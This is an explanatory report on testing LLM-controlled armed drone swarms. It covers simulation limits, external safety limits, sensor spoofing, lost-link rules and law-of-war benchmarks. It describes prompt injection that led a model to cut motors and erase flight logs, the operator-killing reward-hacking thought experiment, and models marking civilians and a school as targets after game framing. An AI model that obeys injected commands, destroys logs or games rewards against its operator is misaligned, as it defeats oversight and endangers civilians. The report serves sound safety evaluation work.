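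Some simulated opponents should adapt during the fight. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) compared people and language models in games against simple programs, some of which adapted. Both usually won less often against the programs that adapted. An enemy who has watched the drones search the woods from west to east three times will probably hide the launcher in the part they have just searched.

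The test officer should also hold back some opponents until the final test. Developers tune their systems to the opponents they know, sometimes without meaning to, so good results against those opponents may not carry over to others. In *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a study of a card game, the ranking of 20 trained programs against each other did not predict their results against language models (the correlation was −0.12). Once the developers have seen detailed results against a held-back opponent, the next test needs a new one. The last opponent should be trained specifically to beat the frozen system.

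To measure what the language model adds, engineers can replace it with a conventional assignment algorithm in one set of fights and with random but valid plans in another, keeping everything else the same. The replacement must get the same information and time limits as the model. If the system wins 80% of fights with the model and 79% with random plans, the wins come mostly from the controllers below it. In Zou and colleagues' battle, the conventional algorithm scored higher than every language model.

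The wording of orders needs its own test, and the HIVE benchmark was an early demonstration of how much it can matter. *Harnessing Language for Coordination* (Anne, Syrkis and colleagues, 2024) describes a strategy game in which a player directs up to 2,000 spearmen, archers and cavalry through a language model. The model writes one plan before the fight, and simple programs carry it out. Nine models each faced five tests, with ten wordings of the order for each test. The work received funding from the research arm of the Swiss defence procurement agency.

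The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, won 19 of 50 fights, and Gemini 2.0 won 18. The ten wordings differed only in details, such as "make a plan" or "design a plan" and "north" or "top", but these could drastically alter the plan and its result. Following markers on a map was by far the easiest test, and Gemini 2.0 passed it with every wording. No model passed any of the other four tests more than four times in ten. When the researchers removed the player's advice and asked two of the models to find a strategy themselves, results generally got worse, and neither model won in two of the four scenarios.

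All nine models are now old, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already reached 26 wins before the study was finished. The scores are therefore out of date, but the method is still sound. HIVE also reported losses, ties and invalid plans separately, which a single win rate would not show. The invented results below, for two systems with 200 fights each, show why this matters.

| Result | System 1 | System 2 |
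|---|---|---|
| Wins | 160 | 150 |
| Draws | 8 | 36 |
| Losses | 32 | 14 |
| Fights in which civilians came to harm | 11 | 1 |
| Fights in which the system broke a rule | 19 | 2 |

System 1 has the higher win rate, 80% against 75%, but that difference could easily be chance. The difference in civilian harm is much harder to explain by chance. System 2 also loses less than half as often as System 1. Most commanders would choose System 2 if they saw all these results, but win rates alone would point them to System 1.

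These rows should stay separate, because in a combined score enough wins could make up for dead civilians. There should also be a limit on civilian harm and broken rules that no number of wins can offset. Even harmless choices about scoring can change a ranking. When *Alpha-Kitten* counted matches won instead of single games, one program fell from second place to ninth. Some events will be too rare for ordinary fights to reveal. After 200 fights without harm to civilians, such harm could still occur in about 1.5% of fights, so testers also need scenarios designed to put civilians in danger.

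### What simulators leave out

A simulated fight includes only what its developers programmed. The vision-language commander saw the entire arena from above, a view few commanders have in a real battle. HIVE gave its models the exact position and health of every unit. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) acknowledges that its system relies on perfect real-time radio links and does not account for limited bandwidth, delay or jamming.

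A simulator can also model something inaccurately. UAV-FPG simulates jamming, but its radio channels lie between 150 and 250 megahertz, while the defended drone can spread its signal over 2,400 megahertz, 24 times the width of that band. Yang and colleagues describe the 2,400-megahertz figure as a default setting that keeps two modes of operation clearly apart. That is acceptable for comparing learning methods, but the results cannot be used to judge how well a real drone would resist a real jammer.

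Weather and deception are harder to simulate. Wind drains batteries and rain blurs camera images, often at the same time. Most simulated enemies are what the software labels them as, so the drones never meet a decoy. None of the three contests includes civilians, so a count of civilian harm would have been zero however the system behaved.

These gaps don't affect every system equally, so the common defence that a simulator is "equally unrealistic for everyone" is wrong. A simulator without jamming favours a swarm that depends on a large remote model over one that carries a simple algorithm on board. The first might win 80% of simulated fights and the second 70%, but the order could reverse as soon as the radio link fails.

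Simulation is the only safe way to run thousands of fights. No armed force could stage 1,100 live battles to tell an 80% win rate from a 75% one, and nobody may put real families into a test of whether a swarm spares them. Engineers can also replay the same moment a hundred times and change one thing, which is impossible in the field. Without simulation, a test officer would have to judge a system on a handful of flights that the vendor has rehearsed.

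This is a strong argument for simulating, but a simulated win rate still doesn't predict results in combat. Simulation is most reliable for finding failures. A swarm that attacks the wrong vehicle in clear weather with perfect radio is unlikely to do better in rain or under jamming, whereas a win in those ideal conditions may not carry over to worse ones.

Engineers can then use unarmed flights to check the simulator. Suppose the simulator is set so that a drone's camera recognises a lorry in 95% of passes, but 100 real passes over a training area give 70%. The engineers enter the measured figure and run the fights again. If the win rate drops from 80% to 55%, the first result depended heavily on the overestimated recognition rate.

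## Checking that limits hold under attack and lost contact

Good results in simulated fights don't show what a system will do when an enemy feeds it false information or jams its radio. The commander of the 12 drones has put the village off limits and banned any attack without approval. Both limits have to hold even if the language model makes a bad plan, someone tampers with its input, or half the drones lose contact.

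### Instructions and outside limits

The simplest way to set a limit is to write it into the prompt, for example "Never fly over the village." A model usually follows such an instruction, but nothing forces it to. Everything else in the prompt, from a drone's status report to a place name on a map, also affects the output. An attacker who can insert text into one of those sources may be able to override the instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

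A limit outside the model is a rule enforced by a separate program, which checks each command before passing it on. If a command would take a drone across a set boundary, the program rejects it, whatever text led the model to produce it.

Ramos Silva and Burke tested both kinds of protection in simulation. They ordered 11 models to fly a drone to a point far outside the permitted zone. The models declined in 48 of 110 flights and sent a forbidden command in the other 62. The separate program rejected the command in all 62 flights, and no drone left the zone. With older control software that had no such boundary, the drone left the zone in nine of 30 flights.

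They also planted a harmful instruction, which included cutting the motors, in the models' input. When the server requests confirmation of a command, a model has to return a one-time code. Grok 4.20 with reasoning switched off returned the code and cut the motors in all ten flights, though the simulated drone was still on the ground each time. With reasoning switched on, it refused every time. Because the model itself supplies the confirmation, this check can catch a mistake but cannot stop a manipulated model.

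The 62 refusals are good but incomplete evidence for external limits. The boundary is two-dimensional, and a separate rule limits altitude. The researchers wrote the attacks and found defects in their own safety checks. A command from another program connected to the drone would also bypass the server. A reviewer should therefore trace every path a command can take to a drone and check that the limit covers all of them.

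The model must also be unable to change the limit. Ramos Silva and Burke's server lets a model change some safety-related autopilot settings after the same kind of confirmation, so a manipulated model could presumably change them too.

### The drone that "killed" its operator

Developers can also try to train a limit into a controller by penalising violations. In 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force told a conference a story that illustrates the difficulty, though it was a thought experiment and nobody ran such a test. In the story, a simulated drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. Its operator sometimes forbade an attack, which kept the drone from earning points, so it killed the operator. After further training penalised killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

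The story went viral as a report of a real simulation. *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (Demarest, 2023) quotes an Air Force spokesperson who said the service had run no such simulation and called the scenario "a hypothetical thought experiment".

The problem it describes is real, and some invented numbers make it clearer. Suppose there are ten missile sites, the operator forbids three of the attacks, and the designers set this reward:

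$$R = 10 \times \text{sites destroyed} - 50 \times \text{operators killed}$$

A drone that obeys earns 70 points, while one that kills the operator and destroys every site earns 50, so the penalty works. But a drone that destroys the tower earns 100, because the reward includes no penalty for doing so. The designers can add one, but they then have to hope that the drone doesn't learn to exploit another gap in the reward during training.

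They could instead award points only for approved strikes. A drone that cut its own link would then earn no further points. But this reward would favour anything that gets more approvals, including camera angles that make a lorry look like a launcher. The same problem occurred harmlessly in the AlphaDogfight Trials, where the winner gained an advantage from safety rules that did not apply to it.

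A controller could learn to destroy the tower only if the simulator let it attack the tower and some of its attempts succeeded. A language model that is not trained during the mission would not learn this in flight. The safest remedy is still a lock outside the controller that releases a weapon only after a fresh message from the operator, so that destroying the tower leaves every weapon locked. This protection disappears if the drone is allowed to attack on its own after losing contact.

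### Six limits to look for

| Limit | In the launcher hunt | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted area | The woods and the road, but not the village | The drone's position is wrong, so it applies the boundary in the wrong place |
| Time window | Strikes only between 14:00 and 14:30 | The drone's clock is wrong |
| Target type | Rocket launchers only | The software recognises a lorry as a launcher |
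| Number of engagements | One strike | Each drone keeps its own count |
| Weapon lock | The warhead stays safe until the operator's release arrives | The lock opens after a software restart |
| Stop command | Ends any attack immediately | The command waits for the language model to respond |

A simple program can enforce the limits on area, time window and count as long as it has the correct position, time and number. The limit on target type is much weaker, because software has to infer the type from a picture and will sometimes be wrong. Reviewers should ask for the software's error rate and not accept the target-type limit as a replacement for the other five limits.

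A swarm can easily exceed the number of engagements it is allowed. If the commander allows one strike and each of the four strike drones enforces that limit separately, they could carry out four strikes if they lose radio contact with each other. The ground station can prevent this by giving permission to one named drone. It should pass the permission to another drone only after the first has confirmed that it gave up the attack, or after the permission has expired.

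### A Swedish drone that chose its own target

In January 2026, a small drone flew over a test range at Karlskoga in Sweden, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, and attacked it with explosives. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) made the test widely known in September. According to the rest of the headline, the drone relied on a human-drawn map, so the software chose its target within the area it marked out.

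People also set the mission's parameters and pressed the button that started it, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the report. A pilot stood by but never intervened, and the radio link stayed up throughout. That puts the human on the loop, provided the pilot could have stopped the attack.

Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), the software maker's own account, describes a drone that used a small image-recognition model and a formula that ranked the detected objects, but no language model. The image-recognition model processed each picture in about 30 milliseconds. The software can switch to a higher-ranked target mid-flight. If it loses sight of the target, it flies to the last known position and looks again.

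"NATO-backed" refers to the company, Scaleout. Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025) reports that a NATO programme selected Scaleout, a spin-off from the university. This doesn't mean that NATO ordered or approved the strike. The drone was part of a project by the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors to build cheap one-way attack drones, according to 24 Канал's *Шведський стартап розробив малу ШІ-модель для автономного розпізнавання й атаки цілей дронами* (2026).

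This is a useful example of bounded autonomy, in which people fix the limits and software makes the decisions within them. However, there is little public information on the six limits. The area limit is the best documented, but Scaleout's article does not mention it or explain whether the drone breaks off if a moving target crosses the boundary. This matters because the software flies after targets it can no longer see. Scaleout lists missile-launcher, command and radar vehicles as its three target types, so the engineering vehicle presumably stood in for one of these. No account describes a time window or a weapon lock, and the pilot never had to use the stop command.

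Scaleout also describes a drone with "no network connection", while InternetUA reports that the connection was continuous. Both can be true if the drone had a link but did not use it. In that case, the test showed that the drone could attack without help, but not how it would behave if it lost a link it depended on.

### False sensor reports

A separate program can refuse a forbidden command, but it cannot easily tell when a permitted command is based on false information. If false reports put the launcher in the northern woods, the model may send all the drones there without breaking any limit.

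*Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (Homaei, Emami and colleagues, 2026) tests defences against this kind of deception. In its simulation, three drones collect data from 20 sensors on the ground. Every five seconds, a language model with eight billion parameters reads reports of each sensor's waiting data, battery and signal, and assigns each drone to a sensor. The attacker changes the reports to make some sensors look urgent and others unimportant. Each mission's score is the number of data packets it loses, so lower is better.

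The defence has five layers. Some of them would work better than others in the launcher hunt.

| Layer | In the study | In the launcher hunt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Origin and range | Rejects reports without a valid authentication code, repeated old reports and physically impossible values | Works in much the same way |
| 2. Cross-check | Compares reported signal and battery values with calculated ones | Works for the group's own drones, but not for an enemy vehicle in an unknown place |
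| 3. Bookkeeping | Checks whether changes in the amount of waiting data add up | Works only in part, for example by rejecting a lorry that "moves" five kilometres in a minute |
| 4. Plan check | Reassigns a drone if any sensor has waited more than 18 rounds | Can reveal a wood that no drone has searched |
| 5. Log and fallback | Records every decision, and switches to a fixed scheduler if at least four of the last five rounds brought a rejection | Can take over a search, but should not take over an attack |

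The bookkeeping layer relies on data not vanishing. Suppose a sensor holds 30 packets and the attacker doubles the report to 60. A drone then collects 24 packets and three new ones arrive, so the sensor holds nine and the doubled report is 18. A sensor that held 60 packets before the drone collected 24 must still hold at least 36, so the software can detect that the reports are false without knowing the true number.

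Homaei and colleagues set the average cost of a mission without an attack or a defence at 1 and compared the average cost of each attacked mission with that baseline. The first attacker changes reports on their way to the model. The second controls the program that writes the reports, so it can give them a valid authentication code.

| Defence | Reports changed on the way | Reports false from the start |
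|---|---|---|
| None that works against this attack | 3.13 | 3.16 |
| Detector alone | 5.61 | 5.51 |
| Detector and fixed scheduler | 2.24 | 2.24 |

Layer 1 is the detector for the first attack, and layers 1 and 2 together are the detector for the second. Both detectors rejected every false report, and the attacker almost never got the intended plan any more. Yet they raised the cost by 79% and 74% compared with leaving the attack undetected. This happened because the software responded to each rejection by giving the model the last report it had accepted. Since the attack never stopped, that report grew older, and the model kept planning for a situation that no longer existed.

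The fixed scheduler did better because it does not use the live reports or the language model. It sends drones to sensors within reach that have waited a long time and had a lot of data in the last trusted report. The cost was still more than twice that of an undisturbed mission, and the fixed scheduler was in charge about 93% of the time. A reviewer should therefore test the fallback as thoroughly as the main system. Homaei and colleagues never ran the scheduler through a whole mission without an attack, so they can't tell how much of the remaining cost it causes.

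Layer 4 detects no false reports, but used alone against the first attack, it removed 37.5% of the extra cost. All five layers together added 2.7% to the cost of a mission without an attack. They also forced attackers who knew the defences to make only very small changes, which kept the average cost at 1.08 or less. But in two of 30 runs, the most capable attacker still caused about 50 extra lost packets, compared with a total of about 40 in a normal mission.

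Most of these numbers do not carry over to combat. The sensors stay at known positions, while an enemy launcher moves and hides. The maximum amount of data that can arrive in one round is also known to the software in advance. An inflatable decoy would easily pass the first layer, because the camera's report would be genuine. Losing a packet is also much less serious than striking the wrong vehicle.

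The distinction between detecting an attack and responding to it does apply to the 12 drones. If their software rejects new reports and keeps using old ones, a strike drone could attack a clearing that the launcher left ten minutes earlier and where foresters are now working. When the software flags its information as unreliable, it should lock the weapons and alert the operator, even if the drones keep searching.

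### When contact is lost

A lost link is a break in contact between a drone and its operator. Jamming, a hill or a broken antenna can cause one. The drone then follows a rule someone chose before the flight, and there are military reasons to choose each of the four usual rules.

| Response | Military case | Danger for an armed drone |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Saves the drone and its warhead for another mission | Carries a live warhead over friendly troops or houses, and may lead the enemy to the launch site |
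| Hover | Keeps the drone in place if the link soon comes back | Makes it an easy target, and it may come down wherever the battery runs out |
| Land | Ends the flight quickly | Leaves explosives where a child or an enemy soldier may find them |
| Continue | Prevents the enemy from stopping an attack by jamming | Nobody can correct a mistake or call off the attack |

Returning also requires the drone to know where it is, which is difficult if the enemy disrupts satellite navigation as well. Fixed-wing drones cannot hover, so they have to circle.

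The right response to lost contact depends on the mission. Ramos Silva and Burke set two of their real drones to land, which made sense for unarmed aircraft inside netted cages. In simulation, a drone continued its 38-minute survey without difficulty while the program that had started it was disconnected for four minutes, because the server held the flight plan. This ability is useful for a camera drone but dangerous for one carrying a warhead.

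The case for letting a drone continue after it loses contact is strongest in the last seconds of an attack, when jamming is often worst. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes small modules made by Ukrainian companies that can steer a drone through those seconds. The US Army has gone further, according to SOFX's *Army Buys Red Dragon Strike Drone as Lethal Autonomy Rules Remain Undefined*, by buying a strike drone that can navigate and classify targets once communications degrade.

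"Continue" can therefore mean finishing an attack on a vehicle that a person approved a few seconds earlier, or finding a new target that nobody has approved. Ukraine accuses Russia of leaving the final choice to software. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone was heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia when it hit a wall, and its debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators believe they can prove that AI chooses the final target of such drones, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which cites The New York Times.

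For the 12 drones, one sensible rule would be to lock the weapons as soon as contact breaks, wait 30 seconds and then return by a route that avoids the village. The military disadvantage is that an enemy with a jammer can disarm the whole group. A commander may decide that this disadvantage is too great in some battles, but should make that decision in writing before the mission, because otherwise the drones would simply follow a default setting.

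Testers should cut the link between drone and operator at every stage of a mission, and in one direction at a time. A drone that still receives orders but cannot send pictures may not count as out of contact, even though its operator can no longer see what it is about to hit. Testers should also check how long contact must be lost before the lost-contact rule applies, because a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 300 metres in 20 seconds.

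### Why a recall may reach only some drones

Suppose the commander learns that the "launcher" is a timber lorry and recalls all 12 drones. One reconnaissance drone has been relaying messages to three others behind a ridge. It receives the recall first, turns for home and breaks the connection, so those three never receive the order. A strike drone receives it and turns back, but its confirmation is lost. Another strike drone is being jammed and follows its lost-link rule. The operator sees confirmations from seven drones and none from the other five, and cannot tell which of the two unconfirmed strike drones is still on its way to the lorry.

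Even without these complications, small risks add up across drones just as they do across orders. If each drone has a 95% chance of receiving the recall, the chance that all 12 do is only about 54%. Sending the recall three times would raise this to more than 99% if every attempt were independent. But a jammer that blocks the first message will probably block the next two, so repetition helps much less under jamming. The relay drone should also pass the recall on and wait for confirmations before it leaves.

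A more reliable design gives each strike drone permission to attack for only a short time, perhaps ten seconds, and the ground station keeps renewing it. If the renewals stop for any reason, the weapon locks. A drone that misses a stop message may keep flying, but it can't attack once its permission runs out.

The stop command must also bypass the language model. In Ramos Silva and Burke's tests, one response from a model typically took 0.6 to 3.1 seconds, with no upper limit, and cutting the motors through the model took two responses. A drone flying at 15 metres per second would travel about 18 to 93 metres during those two responses. They call this the weakest stop in their system and rely on a radio switch that acts directly on the autopilot. If their server's information about the drone is out of date, the server refuses commands that start a movement but still accepts orders to land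 or return.

Cutting the motors is a poor way to stop an armed drone over houses, since the drone and its warhead would fall on them. A test officer should therefore find out what the "stop" command does at each stage of an attack, and after which point it has no effect.

### Records for reconstructing an attack

After a wrongful strike, investigators have to work out whether the order, the model, the recognition software, the operator or the radio link was at fault. They need at least the following records:

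- the commander's words, the software's interpretation of them, and the limits in force
- the model's version, its full input and its exact output
- every command that a separate program refused, changed or passed on
- each drone's position, camera pictures, link status and weapon-lock status
- what the operator saw and did, and when

Investigators need the exact output because running the model again may not reproduce it. Homaei and colleagues gave a model the same prompt twice under slightly different computing conditions. The two answers matched for 1,573 pieces of text and then diverged.

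The clocks also have to agree. If the operator pressed "stop" at 14:07:31 by the ground station's clock and the warhead exploded at 14:07:32 by the drone's, a two-second difference between the clocks makes it impossible to tell which came first.

The model must not be able to write to these records. In six of the ten flights in which Grok 4.20 cut the motors, it also erased the drone's flight logs. Ramos Silva and Burke could still judge what had happened because they kept a separate flight recorder, the server's log and a copy of the radio traffic. In Homaei and colleagues' log, each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry invalidates all the later ones. This reveals tampering, but it can't correct an entry that was false when the software wrote it or restore a deleted log, so a second copy elsewhere is still necessary.

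A one-way attack drone usually destroys its own records when it explodes, so it has to transmit them before impact. It cannot do this if jamming has cut the link, and the attacks with the least human supervision then leave the least evidence. The Ukrainian investigators had to work from wreckage, which can show what chips and software a drone carried, but seldom what its camera saw in the last seconds or what its operator had ordered.

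## Testing for harm to civilians and unlawful orders

A drone can obey all six limits and still kill the wrong person. If the launcher is outside the village, the time window is open and the operator has released the weapon, none of the limits prevents a strike while a farmer is walking past. The law of war, or international humanitarian law, has rules for such cases, but they depend on people and circumstances that software cannot look up on a map.

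### Three rules and what testers can score

*Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) names three principles that bind the parties to a conflict: distinction, proportionality and precautions. Their best-known wording is in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Testers can score part of each principle, but another part needs human judgement.

| Rule | What it requires | What testers can score | What needs judgement |
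|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only fighters and military objects, never civilians, and never fighters who have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight | How often the system marks a farmer, an ambulance or a wounded soldier as a target | Whether a villager bringing supplies to the launcher is taking a direct part in the fighting |
| Proportionality | Do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage | Whether the system counts the people nearby correctly and shows the operator the number | How much civilian harm would be excessive for one launcher |
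| Precautions | Do everything feasible to verify the target and reduce the harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful | Whether the system took a second look, and whether it stopped when a child appeared | Whether five more minutes of watching were feasible while the launcher was getting ready to fire |

Scores for distinction depend heavily on how hard the test is. In *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), three models that can read images defended against simulated drones. Each approaching object had a 70% chance of being hostile, a 15% chance of being a bird and a 15% chance of being a civilian drone. Over 240 games, each model engaged at most one bird but engaged civilian drones dozens of times or more. If birds had been the only harmless objects, the models would have looked almost perfect. The test did not include people, but a farmer with a rake could be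 mistaken for a fighter in the same way. A test set therefore needs plenty of civilians who look like fighters from the air.

No formula sets how many civilian deaths are acceptable for destroying a launcher, so testers cannot mark every proportionality decision right or wrong. They can still check whether the system is consistent, for example by showing it the same launcher with no civilians nearby, then with two, then with 20. If it recommends the strike more strongly with 20 civilians nearby than with two, something is wrong, whatever the legal limit is.

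Shoker and Dorsey argue that the law can hold an armed force to a higher standard of precaution when its technology makes additional precautions feasible. A commander with eight camera drones could find it harder than a commander with one drone to justify a strike after a single blurred picture. The test officer should therefore record both the precautions the system took and those that were available but not taken.

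Shoker and Dorsey also object to testing the model alone. A model that does acceptably on a fixed set of questions may behave very differently when people in a command post are handling thousands of its outputs in a hurry. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, add that whether a system is permissible usually depends more on the context and limits of its use than on the system itself. Good test results from an empty forest therefore don't show that a system is acceptable to use in a market town.

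### What Vals AI found

*Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), published on 17 November by the model-testing company Vals AI, tested whether commercial models would help to find targets and which targets they picked. Vals AI researchers Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov ran three exercises. These covered 14 models from eight developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

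The first exercise used a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, built as a 3D scene with trenches, villages, soldiers, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. The scene had almost 200 camera views, and the models were asked to mark targets in images from attack, bomber and observer drones. In the second, a model looked at a long series of images and reported whether people were visible. A simulated strike followed each report of people, and the model then saw the result. The third used real satellite images of Minab in Iran, where a school stands beside a military complex. An American strike hit that school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 civilians, mostly children.

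*You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 marked at least one target 71% of the time, compared with 36% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 6% for GPT-6 Astra. Models that refused usually complied when the task was presented as a game.

These rates measure compliance, so marking a tank counts the same as marking a nurse. Vals AI reports that models "often" marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers in the drone images, but a reviewer also needs to know how many times each group was visible and how many times the model marked it. The researchers had asked for military targets, so a model that marked an ambulance was carrying out a lawful order incorrectly, not obeying an unlawful one.

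The Minab results are more precise, because EconoTimes gives 32 trials for each condition. When the researchers did not present the task as a game, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of trials (22 of 32, with a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 82%). Three OpenAI models never marked it under that condition. That is a better result, but the models may have either recognised the school and left it out or refused to mark anything. The difference matters because an armed force could install a version that refuses less, and the school would then be protected only if the model recognised it and left it out.

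Testers can separate the two by also reporting how often a model marks civilians when it does answer. NEWSru.co.il's *ИИ выбирал мирных жителей, скорые и школу в Иране в качестве военных целей* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 92% of its trials with satellite images. If these were the same trials, it marked the school in about three quarters of those in which it marked anything. Its predecessor from a year earlier, Claude Opus 4.5, marked a target in only 6% of trials.

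In the second exercise, most models continued after seeing casualties. GPT-6 Astra went through all 30 locations, and 20 of its reports led to an image of the aftermath. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted in its written reasoning that a scene seemed to show casualties and added, "that's fine, just report". This is disturbing to read, but a correct report that "people are visible" can save lives as well as end them, depending on how the rest of the system uses it. In the launcher hunt, the same answer could lead the operator to call off a strike.

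Vals AI did not measure how accurately the models find targets, whether their answers comply with the law of war, or how they perform in real military work. It did not ask them to decide on a strike, and most of the drone images were computer-generated. The researchers considered general-purpose models too slow and too demanding for live targeting at the time. They were more worried that people would use such models to label battlefield footage for training smaller systems.

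The tests also used ordinary commercial versions of the models. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* argues that general-purpose models would probably need extensive training on battlefield data to do such work reliably. That training could lead a model to mark fewer ambulances, refuse fewer requests, or both. An armed system might also contain a separate recognition program, a list of protected buildings and a person who checks each target, any of which could stop a strike on the school.

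Developers can also add safeguards outside the model. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), published two months before the Vals study, calls safety measures on the company's platform necessary, including classifiers, which are programs that screen requests or answers. No classifier blocked Vals AI's researchers. After the study, Anthropic told TechCrunch that the examples broke its rules and that it was developing more safeguards, while OpenAI said it was working on changes to its models that cover drones. Platform safeguards apply only when customers use the company's own service, so they don't cover an open model that someone runs on a private computer.

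### Benchmarks for the law of war

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the strongest attempt to score legal compliance directly. They built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names and asked nine models for a plan for each. The scenarios include human shields, cultural sites and military targets next to protected buildings. Three experts in military law turned the legal principles into checklists. The proportionality checklist uses past cases to compare the expected military advantage with the expected harm.

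The last column below gives the main score, which is the share of legal constraints that a model's plan respected. The other two give the share of scenarios the model refused and the share of constraints it mentioned.

| Model | Refused | Mentioned the constraint | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.1% | 90.4% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18.4% | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 82.5% | 85.0% |
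| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.4% | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2.9% | 75.4% | 79.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.1% | 70.1% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.7% | 30.2% | 38.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 1.5% | 28.7% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5% | 25.4% | 31.0% |

Even 92% is low for this purpose. If a mission had ten such constraints and the model's mistakes were independent, the model would break at least one of them in 57% of missions. Disproportionate force made up 38% of all violations, attacks on protected sites 27%, and indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19%.

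The last three models are the ones small enough to run on a drone or a laptop, and they often approved strikes on hospitals without noting that hospitals are protected. Compression, which shrinks a model by storing its numbers less precisely, made them worse. When Li and colleagues cut Llama 3.2 from 16 bits per number to four, its compliance fell from 31% to 7.5%. Legal tests of a large model at headquarters therefore reveal little about a small model on a drone, which has to be tested in the compressed version that will fly.

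Models that mentioned more constraints also complied with more of them. Li and colleagues conclude that most violations happen because a model fails to identify a rule, not because it identifies the rule and breaks it anyway. This is plausible, and if it is right, software could reduce violations by adding a list of nearby hospitals and schools to the prompt. But larger models may be better at both mentioning constraints and complying with them, so the effect of adding such a list would have to be tested.

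Their claim that refusals are "completely decoupled" from compliance is too strong. Across all nine models, the two rates rise together, with a correlation of about 0.7, mainly because the small models rarely refuse and rarely comply, although among the three closed models the one that refused most was not the most compliant. A better argument against relying on refusals is that they varied by region. The closed models refused scenarios from the Arab-Israeli conflict but none from the former Soviet Union, where the violence and legal dilemmas were just as serious.

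Three of the tested models, including the two with the highest scores, also served as judges. The checklists left little room for judgement, but a test officer should have lawyers mark a sample as well. The scenarios are written descriptions, so a model that spares a hospital in the test may still fail to recognise one from the air.

An earlier study, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), separates clear breaches from doubtful cases, a distinction worth copying. Three models played six countries in 90 simulated crises. Each country chose three actions from a list on each of 14 turns. Some targets were purely civilian, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Others were dual-use, such as a bridge or a power station, which may be lawful to attack, depending on the circumstances.

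Gemini 2.5 struck at least one civilian target in 16.7% of runs, GPT-4o in about a third and LLaMA 3.1 in 66.7%. These models are old. A run contained up to 252 choices, and Gemini averaged 0.9 civilian strikes per run, so it chose a civilian target less than 0.4% of the time. Dual-use strikes were far more common, about 15 to 17 per run, and did not differ significantly between the models, so counting them together with civilian strikes would have hidden the more important difference in civilian strikes.

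Drinkall also found that expected civilian casualties per strike on these two kinds of target rose from 16.5 early in a crisis to 27.7 late in it. Tests with single images cannot reveal this kind of increase, so the test officer should also score long missions from beginning to end.

Simulated crises between states reveal little else about how a drone would behave. In such simulations, including Kenneth Payne's 2026 study of nuclear crises, a model plays a government and decides whether to threaten, negotiate or attack. The software in the launcher hunt has to decide whether a person beside a lorry is a soldier. A model that is cautious about nuclear war could still mistake a civilian holding a rake for a soldier with a rifle.

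### Refusal and obedience

A model's refusal, which safety researchers usually count as a success, can be a failure for a soldier waiting for an answer. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) argue this on behalf of the armed forces in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. They work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military models, so they have a commercial interest in the argument. US Army veterans wrote 221 questions that a soldier might legitimately ask but that a model might treat as unsafe. Of the 31 public models tested, the one that refused most often refused 98.2% of the questions, and DeepSeek R1, which refused least, answered only two thirds.

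FitzGerald and colleagues argue that military work is violent by nature and that soldiers have to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them. A model that withholds information in a dangerous moment can lead to deaths. They want military models that never refuse a legitimate question, but would keep safety behaviour that does not interfere with a mission.

Refusals can endanger civilians as well. If the operator asks whether anyone is within 50 metres of the launcher, a model that declines because the question concerns a strike will not report a farmer within that distance. A refusal in the middle of an attack can also leave a drone with only its last instruction.

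However, a commander who wants to commit a crime has always needed other people to carry it out, and each of them can object. Soldiers have a duty to disobey a clearly unlawful order. Twelve drones controlled by a model that never refuses would, if ordered to, attack the launcher's wounded crew as readily as they would search for the launcher. FitzGerald and colleagues' questions cannot show how serious this problem is because they are all legitimate, so a model that also obeyed every criminal order would get a perfect score.

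Some models can recognise an unlawful order when someone describes it. Wilkins reports in *Hegseth’s New Pentagon AI Is Telling Military Personnel His Boat Strike Was Completely Illegal* that the Pentagon's chatbot called an order to kill two survivors "unambiguously illegal". But a drone's software seldom receives such a full description. The same order might arrive as coordinates, with no mention of survivors. A model would have no reason to object unless it recognised the survivors in the image.

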